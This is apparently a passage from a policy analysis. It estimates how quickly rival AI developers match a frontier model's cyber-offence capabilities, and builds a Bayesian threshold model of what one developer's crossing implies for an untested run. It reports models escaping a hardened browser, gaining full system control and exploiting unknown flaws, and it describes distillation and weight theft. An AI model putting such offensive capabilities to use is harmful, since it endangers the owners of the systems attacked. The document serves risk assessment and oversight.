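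Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds that Anthropic's partners received the stronger version on 7 April and were already using it when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The apparent tie between the two models came largely from AISI's tests of an outdated Mythos checkpoint.

Mythos Preview's earlier checkpoint completed three attempts in ten, and its newer one completed six. In May, GPT-5.5 also had three completions, against six for the newer Mythos. So in this case, the choice of checkpoint mattered as much as the choice of developer. A claim that developer B's model matches developer A's has to include the versions compared, and it may be out of date within weeks.

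Some of the drift could be luck. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, they would split the successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37 percent of the time. GPT-5.5's count rose from one to two to three over the same weeks, and chance alone could easily explain that. The case for a real improvement in Mythos Preview rests more on Cooling Tower and other benchmarks.

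A model's capabilities can change between checkpoints, so a regulator who tests an early checkpoint of B's model could misjudge the gap between B and A. The regulator could wrongly conclude that B is far behind if the checkpoint scores well below A's model, or that B has caught up if it matches an early checkpoint of A's. It would be safer to compare the best version each developer has at the time, with an allowance for further post-training.

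### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI built an index from about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits known flaws. It compared recent models' scores on the index with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The newer version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

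In early April, Mythos Preview reached the level that the trend predicted for early November. GPT-5.5 could still nearly match it within weeks because it was ahead of the trend too. In late April, it reached the level predicted for late July. On the central estimates, OpenAI was about three and a half months of trend progress behind. The uncertainty intervals for the two models overlap, so the gap could be much smaller or larger.

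The size of the gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI notes that the models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid differences in exploit development. Newer, harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench revealed those differences. Scores on AISI's expert tasks were below the maximum, but those tasks tested a wider range of skills and may have been run on the older checkpoint.

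OpenAI caught up with Anthropic about as fast as these estimates suggest. In July 2026, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on AISI's network attack, ahead of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. That was at most 15 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the most capable models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. A forecaster who assumed that every rival was on the trend line would not have expected anyone to match Mythos Preview until November.

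Other developers' models may have matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, before Anthropic announced it. In curl, a heavily audited software library whose developers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed the earlier tools. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above in May. But Anthropic was also giving partners up to $100 million in credits to search for vulnerabilities, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model.

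### Unknown flaws in well-defended software

The longest gap is in the most dangerous skill, finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws without human help. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview could do this in major operating systems and web browsers. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on similar targets with days of computing time. The model found promising flaws and partly exploited some, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the model mainly lacked judgement about which flaws to pursue and how to turn a crash into a usable exploit.

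OpenAI reached that point with Astra four to five months after Anthropic's announcement. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was "Critical". *Path to Astra* (2026) records that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and taken over the host machine, and in a hardened operating system it had gone from an ordinary user account to full control.

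OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the 3 September release of Astra, the company's first "Critical" model. OpenAI's threshold requires working exploits of every severity in many well-defended systems, or entirely new attack strategies against such targets. Anthropic did not assess Mythos Preview against that definition, so the comparison between the two models is loose. Mythos Preview may have met the threshold, which would make OpenAI the follower, or it may have fallen short, in which case Astra was the first to cross.

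The companies' own thresholds barely reflected the advances in cyber ability in April. GPT-5.5 kept the "High" cyber rating that OpenAI had given GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview but said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. A halt tied to either company's formal thresholds might therefore not have started, even though AISI said the two models represented some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. For automated AI research, there was not yet a first crossing for a second developer to match. OpenAI saw no plausible chance that GPT-5.5 reached its "High" level, and Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview stayed below its own threshold.

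### Google, Meta and xAI

None of the other large US developers is known to have matched Mythos Preview within weeks. Epoch AI collected scores on CyScenarioBench from several companies' reports and confirmed with Irregular that they are comparable. Together with the figures in OpenAI's system card, they give the following success rates:

- Mythos 5: 36.7 percent
- Mythos Preview: 29.2 percent
- GPT-5.5: 26 percent
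- Opus 4.8: 16.6 percent
- GPT-5.4: 9 percent
- Meta's Muse Spark: 0 percent
- Google's Gemini 3 Pro: 0 percent

Meta's zero is the more informative of the two, though zero on a test this hard doesn't show how far behind a model is. Gemini 3 Pro is a poor basis for judging Google's position in April, because Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates from November 2025, five months before Mythos Preview. A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came closer to a threshold. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, says the model reached the company's alert level for cyber but not its critical level.

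Google then built models specially for security work. Popa and Flynn (2026) introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model fine-tuned to find vulnerabilities, on 21 July. Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, came out on 2 September, going by the date of SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026). It scored 86.2 percent on CyberGym, higher than a Claude Mythos model according to SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*. CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program when given a description of the flaw, and Epoch AI suspects that top scores are already about as high as they can go. Google's result therefore shows a match, almost five months later, on one of the easier skills, but not whether its model could turn a flaw into a working attack.

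Some developers have no recorded match because their models were not tested. AISI's April chart of the network attack covers nine models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, and Epoch AI's list for CyScenarioBench includes no xAI models. An xAI or Google model might have completed the attack in the spring without any public record. Moonshot AI is the next developer known to have a model that completed it. Its Kimi K3 did so in July, late enough that it could have learned from earlier models.

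The record suggests that the delay depends on which company developer B is. If either OpenAI or Anthropic has just crossed a threshold in cyber offence, the other is likely to have a model of similar ability within a few months, and may have one already. If B is Meta, the limited evidence suggests a longer delay, though a scale-wide halt would cover all three companies.

### Compute and the choice of cases

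None of this shows how similar two models trained with the same amount of compute would be, because neither company has said how much it used. The training sections of the system cards for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 give no figures. The closest thing to an estimate is Sam McCandlish's remark that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and Mythos Preview may be one of the exceptions. If Mythos Preview took several times as much compute as GPT-5.5, their near tie would suggest that OpenAI was much more efficient, and a rule based on run size might have covered only one of them.

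Release dates also depend on business decisions. A company can hold back a finished model for safety testing or for lack of chips, or rush one out after a rival's announcement. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before announcing it, while the earliest public trace of GPT-5.5 is from three weeks before its release. The gap between the dates on which the models first had the capability could therefore be longer or shorter than the 16 days between their announcements.

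Two cases are also very few. Even if both were clean matches, and the true chance of a quick follower were only 22 percent, there would still be a 5 percent probability of seeing one both times. The cases aren't independent, since they involve the same two companies in the same order, and both companies were among the leaders before the crossing. Developers that fall short have little reason to publicise it, so successful followers are easier to find than unsuccessful ones.

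## How much should one crossing change the probability for an untested run?

In a simple probability model, if B's model starts with a 20 percent chance of crossing the threshold, A's crossing raises that chance to between 44 and 65 percent. A starting chance of 2 percent rises to between 17 and 42 percent. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates for any real run, because published data supply only some of the inputs. The probability model is still useful for identifying which facts about A, B and other developers should change the probability most.

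### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

The prior is the probability an observer gives to B's model crossing before hearing A's result, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The observer gets from one to the other using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable A's result would be if B's model crosses than if it doesn't. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

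posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose A's model crosses in 44 percent of the cases where B's does and in 14 percent of the cases where B's doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 44/14, or about 3.1. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 3.1 gives posterior odds of 0.77, or a probability of 0.77/1.77, which is 44 percent. (The 44 appears twice because A and B start with the same prior.) If A's model were equally likely to cross in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and the observer would learn nothing about B.

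The 44 and the 14 have to come from some account of how the two runs are related.

### A model of two runs

Give each run a margin, which is positive if the model crosses the danger threshold and negative if it falls short:

margin = log10(C) + S + D + M

C is training compute. S is a term shared by all developers that reflects how hard the threshold is to reach with current methods. D is the developer effect and M is the model effect. All the terms are in powers of ten of compute, so a developer with D = 1 gets as much from its compute as a typical developer would from ten times as much.

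If A and B have matched compute, the only thing their margins have in common is S. Assume that S, D and M are independent and follow bell curves. The correlation between the two margins is then the shared variance divided by the total:

ρ = var(S) / (var(S) + var(D) + var(M))

For two runs by the same developer, D is common too, so var(D) joins var(S) in the numerator.

The variance of S measures the observer's uncertainty about a single value, whereas the variances of D and M measure real differences between developers and between models. A's crossing is informative about B only because it reduces the uncertainty about S. An observer who already knew exactly how much compute a typical run needs to cross would learn nothing about B from A.

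Geneticists have used the same calculation for decades. In the liability-threshold model, which *On the relationship between the heritability and the attributable fraction* credits to Falconer, many small genetic and environmental risks add up to an unobserved liability, and a person falls ill if it exceeds a threshold. Relatives share some of their genes, so their liabilities are correlated. *Family-based genetic risk prediction of multifactorial disease* uses this model to calculate a person's risk when a sibling has the disease. The affected sibling corresponds to A, and the person whose risk is being calculated corresponds to B.

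### Worked numbers

Measure each margin in standard deviations from its mean. With a prior of q = 20 percent, a run crosses if it is more than t = 0.842 standard deviations above the mean. The probability that both runs cross is

P(both) = q² + ∫ from 0 to ρ of exp(−t² / (1 + r)) / (2π√(1 − r²)) dr

The q² is what two unrelated runs would give, and the integral is what the correlation adds. For ρ = 0.5:

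1. q² is 0.040.
2. The integral is 0.047, so P(both) is 0.087.
3. Dividing by the 0.2 probability that A crosses gives 0.436, or 44 percent.

For ρ = 0.8, the integral is 0.089, P(both) is 0.129 and the posterior is 65 percent. With a prior of 2 percent, t is 2.054 and q² is 0.0004. P(both) is then 0.0034 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.0085 for ρ = 0.8, so the posteriors are 17 and 42 percent.

| Prior | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
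|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.5% | 17% | 42% |
| 5% | 10% | 24% | 50% |
| 20% | 28% | 44% | 65% |
| 50% | 56% | 67% | 80% |

At ρ = 0.5, the likelihood ratio rises as the prior falls, from 2 at a prior of 50 percent to 3.1 at 20 percent and 10 at 2 percent. An unexpected crossing is stronger evidence that the threshold is easier to reach than people thought.

Another developer's crossing is strong evidence, but when crossings are rare, B's model may well be the first to cross, and a rule that waits for an earlier crossing would miss it. Family history has the same weakness as a predictor of disease. Do, Hinds and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Family History and SNPs for Predicting Risk of Complex Disease*, found that it predicts common diseases fairly well and rare ones poorly. Nearly everyone's relatives are free of a given rare disease, including the relatives of most people who will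 get it.

### Which inputs the data can supply

We can estimate the spread of developer and model effects from the regression by Mertens and colleagues. Their ten developer effects have a standard deviation of 0.364 in log-odds. Dividing by the slope of 0.789 converts this to 0.46 powers of ten in compute, or a factor of about 2.9. For model effects, the 41-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is 1.61 powers of ten. Those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart on a bell curve, so the standard deviation of M is 0.63 powers of ten, or a factor of about 4.3.

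Both figures are rough, because errors in the compute data inflate them and there are only ten developers. Even if the ten effects were exact, a 95 percent interval for the developer spread would run from about 0.32 to 0.84. The models are also not a random sample of the runs a regulator would care about. Cai and colleagues similarly describe the model families in their statistical framework as a working grouping, not a sample from all possible families. Leading developers may differ less than this. If both spreads were half as large, a correlation of 0.5 would become 0.8.

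With these spreads, var(D) + var(M) is 0.61, and the correlation depends on how unsure the observer is about S:

| Typical error in locating the threshold, as a factor of compute | Correlation between developers |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 0.8 |

At ρ = 0.5, a prior of 20 percent means the observer expected a typical run of this size to need about 8.5 times as much compute to cross the threshold.

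For another run by A, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.67 because both runs share D. A prior of 20 percent then becomes 55 percent instead of 44, and a prior of 2 percent becomes 29 percent instead of 17. This is a reason to halt A's other runs even if the evidence about B is too weak to act on. The difference isn't dramatic, because most of the variation between runs comes from the individual model rather than the developer.

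No dataset gives the uncertainty about S. Estimating it would require a record of past danger thresholds, listing the compute forecast to be necessary to cross each one and the compute it actually took. Cyber offence and biology might provide one entry each, but nobody published such a forecast for either.

Hierarchical models, which estimate each group's value and how much the groups differ, show why one or two entries aren't enough. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows that with one or two groups and a flat prior, the estimated spread between groups is infinite. Data can also never rule out a spread of zero. The record so far is compatible with both extremes. For S, an infinite spread would mean a correlation of 1, so A's crossing would prove that B's model crosses. With a spread of zero, A's crossing would provide no evidence about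 B.

The choice of prior can still matter with as many as eight groups. In Gelman's example of eight experiments on coaching for the SAT, a US college admission test, two priors that statisticians had considered neutral gave clearly different estimates of how much the effects varied across schools. He recommends a weakly informative prior, which rules out only values that common sense already excludes. Here, the scale of the test makes a spread above about 100 points unrealistic. *Fitting multilevel models when the number of groups is small* (2019) likewise advises thinking hard about how large the effects could be, because the default flat prior can cause serious problems.

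Common sense can also narrow S. An observer who has seen how current models score on the easier parts of a dangerous-capability test is unlikely to be off by a factor of a million in estimating the compute needed to pass the whole test. But given the record of AI forecasting, they shouldn't claim to be right within a factor of 1.5. A typical error between 3-fold and 100-fold seems a generous range, and gives correlations from 0.27 to 0.87.

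### How A's model crossed

The figures so far assume the observer knows only that A's model crossed. Details of the crossing can change the posterior a lot. The examples below all start from a prior of 20 percent and a correlation of 0.5, which give a posterior of 44 percent without those details.

The probability for B depends on how far A's model passed the threshold. It is 31 percent if A's model only just crossed, and 54 percent if it would still have crossed with a thirteenth of its compute. A developer that tests checkpoints every few weeks will usually catch a crossing soon after it happens, so the margin will tend to be small. The 31 percent figure is then the better guide for a run that stops at the same compute.

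The probability for B also depends on why A's model crossed. If general benchmarks show that A's model is about as efficient as most, the crossing must be due mainly to the threshold being easier than expected, and the probability for B rises to 67 percent. If they show that A's model is ten times as efficient as most, an unusual recipe explains much of the result, and the probability for B is only 34 percent. A's compute and general scores are therefore worth disclosing along with the crossing, and A could disclose both without revealing the recipe.

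In biology, the probability should also account for the chance that B filtered its training data. If an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that filtering put the capability out of reach, they should multiply the probability by 0.7, which lowers it from 44 percent to 31 percent.

Doubt about A's result also weakens the inference. The probability for B is 44 percent if A's model crossed and 14 percent if it didn't, so an observer who is 80 percent sure that it crossed should put the probability for B at 38 percent (0.8 × 44 + 0.2 × 14). If A has only failed to rule out the capability, and the observer gives even odds that the model has it, the probability for B is 29 percent.

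### Differences in compute

B's run will rarely match A's exactly. The table shows how the probabilities change with B's compute when a run of A's size has a prior of 20 percent.

| B's compute relative to A's | Before A's result | After A's result |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 4% | 12% |
| One half | 13% | 32% |
| The same | 20% | 44% |
| Ten times | 53% | 80% |

If B is halfway through a run that will match A's, the probability is about 32 percent for the current model and 44 percent for the finished one, setting aside post-training. The difference is modest because a factor of two in compute is small compared with the variation between models.

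A tenfold difference in compute changes the probability of crossing by more than A's crossing does. Without any trigger, a run with ten times A's compute would have a 53 percent probability of crossing, compared with 44 percent for a matched run after A has crossed. A halt on every run above A's compute would therefore cover many runs that are much more likely than B's to cross.

Outsiders' errors about compute act like extra model effects, because they are separate for each run. If estimates of B's compute relative to A's are typically wrong by a factor of two, the correlation falls only slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.47. A consistent error in one direction is worse, because the observer then reads the wrong row of the table.

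### Tested models that did not cross

Other developers may have tested models of similar size and found them below the danger threshold. Such results would be as relevant as A's crossing, though harder to find.

Once S is fixed, the runs in the model are independent. Each run at matched compute crosses with the same probability p, which is high if the threshold is easy and low if it is hard. If A's model crossed and k others didn't, the probability for B is

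average of p²(1 − p)^k / average of p(1 − p)^k

where the averages are over the possible values of S. *Accounting for age of onset and family history improves power* treats families in a similar way, with sick relatives above the threshold and healthy ones below it.

| Other tested models | Posterior at ρ = 0.5 | Posterior at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 65% |
| One did not cross | 33% | 40% |
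| Two did not cross | 27% | 30% |
| Three did not cross | 22% | 24% |

Three failures almost cancel the crossing's effect on the probability, and the result barely depends on which correlation is right. Four tested models provide a small sample of what runs of this size can do, so the observer relies less on a guess about S. A second crossing instead raises the probability from 44 to 57 percent.

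Whether the other three models' failures to cross cancel out the one crossing depends on the prior. If the prior was 2 percent, those models were unlikely to cross, so their failures are weak evidence. At a correlation of 0.5, they lower the posterior from 17 percent to 10 percent, which is still five times the prior.

A failure counts in full only if the test was comparable. If the failed model had a tenth of A's compute, the posterior falls only from 44 percent to 40. Weak elicitation also makes a failure less informative. So does testing an early checkpoint, which is like examining a young relative who is healthy now but may still develop the disease.

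A regulator could test three or four existing models of about A's size instead of arguing about priors. This would do more to settle the probability for B than any refinement of the statistics, and it wouldn't require B's cooperation.

### The first model to cross

If several developers train with the same compute, the first model to cross is likely to be unusually efficient. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives a formula for how far the higher of two independent draws tends to exceed the average:

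√((σ1² + σ2²) / 2π)

Given the combined spread of developer and model effects, the better of two runs is typically about 2.8 times (0.44 orders of magnitude) as efficient as an average one, and the best of ten is typically about 16 times as efficient. An observer who assumes that B gets as much from its compute as A did is comparing B with the best run, not a typical one.

The 44 percent already allows for this. The calculation weighs all the ways A's model could have crossed, some involving an easy threshold and others an efficient model. On average, given a crossing, the threshold is about six times easier to reach than expected, measured in compute, and A's model is about six times as efficient as a typical one. Only the easier threshold makes a crossing by B more likely. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (2014) describes the general principle that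 a posterior average is immune to selection bias. Subtracting more from the 44 percent because A came first would therefore count the same thing twice.

The exception is when being first carries extra information. If A was first because three comparable models were tested and fell short, counting those failures lowers the probability to 22 percent. If the observer knows that four developers tested matched models but hears only that at least one crossed, the probability is 35 percent. It would be 44 percent if the model that crossed had been picked in advance.

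Luck in testing is a separate problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the true value of the option with the highest estimate will on average be lower than that estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes the similarity to the winner's curse in auctions, where the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the cost. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) shows that the largest few results in any big batch also overstate the true values on average.

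If ten models, or ten checkpoints of one model, take a dangerous-capability test with only a few attempts each, the highest score is probably partly due to chance. Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism", which means moving the estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing the score. For example, if models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the test error has a standard deviation of 5, a model that scores 20 points above the mean has a true score that is, on average, only 16 points above it. The simplest protection is to test A's model again before the trigger takes effect and ignore the original score. The second score will also contain some error, but nobody will have selected it for being high.

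A model can cross first because it used more compute, even if it is no more efficient than others. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, the model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as the one at the 5th. If compute and efficiency are unrelated, that spread would account for about 60 percent of a leading model's typical advantage, and efficiency for the other 40. GPT-4.5, for instance, led their sample because of its compute. If the first model to cross is also the largest by far, it may be no more efficient than others, and its crossing is better evidence about any run that later reaches the same size. Frontier runs differ less in compute than the full sample does, so efficiency probably accounts for more than 40 percent of the advantage among them.

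### What holds across different priors

A developer facing a halt could fairly object that the 20 percent is invented. No published method produces such a number for a real run, and the posterior depends heavily on it. Across the priors and correlations in the first table, the posterior ranges from 5.5 to 80 percent. Anyone who reports a single posterior without its inputs claims more than the model can support.

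Some conclusions survive the objection because they hold for nearly any inputs:

- **A narrow crossing can't make B's model more likely than not to cross.** At matched compute, if the prior is below 50 percent and A's model only just crossed, the posterior is below 50 percent for every correlation short of 1.
- **One crossing doesn't bring near-certainty.** Getting from 20 percent to 90 would take a correlation of about 0.98. With the published spreads, the observer would have to be unsure of the threshold by a factor of about a million. If the spreads were half as large, the factor would still be about a thousand.
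- **A low prior is no reason to ignore the crossing.** A prior of 2 percent at least doubles even at a correlation of 0.2, and rises more than eightfold at 0.5.
- **The ranking of runs doesn't depend on the prior.** Other things being equal, A's own next run is more likely to cross than B's, and a larger run is more likely to cross than a smaller one.

A's crossing also brings observers' estimates closer together. An observer who starts at 20 percent gives odds 12 times as high as one who starts at 2 percent. After the crossing, that ratio falls to about 4 if the correlation is 0.5 and 2.5 if it is 0.8.

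These conclusions depend more on the bell curves than on the priors. Do and colleagues justify a bell curve for diseases in which many factors each have a small effect. It would fit badly for a disease decided by a single gene. A training run could resemble a single-gene disease if one secret innovation accounts for A's crossing. Extreme model effects would then be more common than the bell curve implies, and a surprising crossing would more often be peculiar to A. This would affect the posteriors for a 2 percent prior most, because they depend on the far ends of the curves, where there is the least data. But if every leading developer found the innovation at about the same time, it belongs in S, and the same surprise would be stronger evidence about B.

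## How does a capability spread after one developer demonstrates it?

A's crossing can be weak evidence about B's model on the day A announces it, but much stronger evidence about what B could build a year later. In the two-run probability model, with a prior of 20 percent and a correlation of 0.5, B's run had a 44 percent chance of crossing at matched compute, assuming both runs used methods from the same period. If methods improve threefold a year, the chance for a run of the same size rises to 53 percent with methods six months newer and 63 percent with methods a year newer. If B also gains a factor of three by training on A's outputs, the chance after a year is 79 percent.

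A model can also improve after its pretraining is finished. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, two months after it released GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the two share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of how capable it thought the new version was at finding and exploiting security flaws. An untested model that is below the danger threshold when another developer's model crosses it could therefore cross it within months, without any new pretraining.

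### Knowledge, papers and people

Rivals first learn that the result is possible. This gives them no method, but it reaches everyone at once and can persuade a company to put chips and staff into something it had considered too risky. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect. One of its examples of copying is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team with little public information came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. A trigger has the same effect, so developers who are notified of a halt also learn what they could achieve.

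Leading developers leave most of their methods out of papers and system cards, but what they do include can still help rivals. When Anthropic explained that Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general training in coding and reasoning, rivals learned that they might not need specialised security data. But Epoch AI points out that even a developer that knew exactly how to copy a new model would need perhaps three months for the training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

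Staff who change employers take with them knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which experiments failed. A new hire could be useful within weeks, though nobody seems to have measured the delay. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller developers such as Mistral AI, but many move the other way. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Staff moves may therefore help the leading developers keep up with one another more than they help developers further behind.

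### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation needs only access to A's model, which A may be selling to the public. B collects many of the model's answers and post-trains its own model on them, so it can start as soon as A's model is available and doesn't have to pretrain again. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, and that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

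Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, and the compute needed for a narrow skill by much more. The distilled model still has to be reasonably large. R1, which activates 37 billion parameters per token, scores 71.5 percent on GPQA. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scores 62.1 percent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scores 33.8 percent.

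Distillation is less useful for skills that a model learns by trial and error, because the developer usually has to build practice environments and do the reinforcement learning itself. Writing exploits is probably such a skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did poorly at writing exploits in July 2026.

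US companies and agencies made a series of accusations about distillation in 2026:

- **February:** Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- **June:** Anthropic accused Alibaba of its largest known case and said distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, cite a letter seen by Reuters.
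- **September:** Anthropic named seven Chinese developers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report, attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, which targeted the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7.
- **September:** US agencies accused six Chinese companies, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

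The accusers are either the US government or competitors of these companies. Chen and Zhang, in China's state-run Global Times, quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Even if every accusation is accurate, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved, and EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure this. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were also much weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, so copying them would probably not have been enough to match it.

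### Theft and independent discovery

Theft of the weights is the fastest channel and passes on the whole capability. The thief needs only enough chips to run the model, so the thief's training compute and efficiency don't matter. A halt on training wouldn't prevent this either. The chance of theft depends on A's security, and an observer should account for it separately. If there is a 10 percent chance that B has a stolen copy and a 44 percent chance that B's own model crosses the threshold, the chance that B has a dangerous model is about 50 percent. If A publishes the weights, B and everyone else can get the same capability by downloading them.

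In independent discovery, B reaches the capability without learning anything from A, because B was already working on the same problem with similar methods. This is apparently how OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks. The delay depends on how far behind B already was, and A can't lengthen it by keeping its work secret.

### Reasoning models after o1

Reasoning models spread through several of these channels at once. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and several other developers followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

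Matching the general ability of o1, the first reasoning model, took a little longer. The full version of o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.7 on Epoch AI's capability index. DeepSeek's updated R1, released five months later in May 2025, scores 142.2. OpenAI had released a stronger model, o3, by then, so it was still ahead.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, see this as a recurring cycle in which one developer finds a new approach and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. They divide language model history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open models caught up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous era. Three eras allow only two such comparisons, and the researchers chose the benchmarks partly by taste. They also say hardly anyone used the open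 model R1 for economically valuable work, so similar benchmark scores may not have meant similar usefulness.

### AISI's study of open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber offence. It compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models that had performed about as well, and found that both were 4 to 7 months behind. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

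The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering or cryptography. AISI took them from a set of 96 so that it could compare the results with those of older models. Eighteen tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models matched the same closed models when AISI used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens.

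In the second part, the models attacked simulated networks. On the 32-step corporate network, each had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model when it came out. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. It also couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

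AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. They were also cheaper to run. One network attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models that all came out before the jumps in April 2026. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

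### Catching up with Mythos Preview

By late 2026 at least one open-weight model had probably caught up with Mythos Preview at attacking networks. Earlier claims of parity were premature. Some people compared GLM-5.2 to Mythos in June, but eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a hacking test in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while Claude Opus with specialised tools solved 35. In July Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, less often than either checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

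GLM-5.3 came closer in August. Z.ai reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, where top scores are close, and trailed only those two on the harder ExploitBench. Independent results were less favourable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its cyber index, at the level of the closed frontier 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release, that level dates to January or February, before Mythos Preview.

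Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October with its weights following in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the defences included real-time antivirus and patched machines. On one network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June and had outscored Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench, so Kimi has probably matched Mythos Preview too, six or seven months after Mythos Preview was announced.

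Ten attempts are too few to rule out a large difference between the two models. The networks also don't test the most dangerous skill, which is exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software. But AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held", so open-weight developers seem to have reproduced at least part of April's jump in about the usual time.

### How long the lag is

Estimates of the lag vary with the skill tested and with what counts as catching up.

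| Comparison | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
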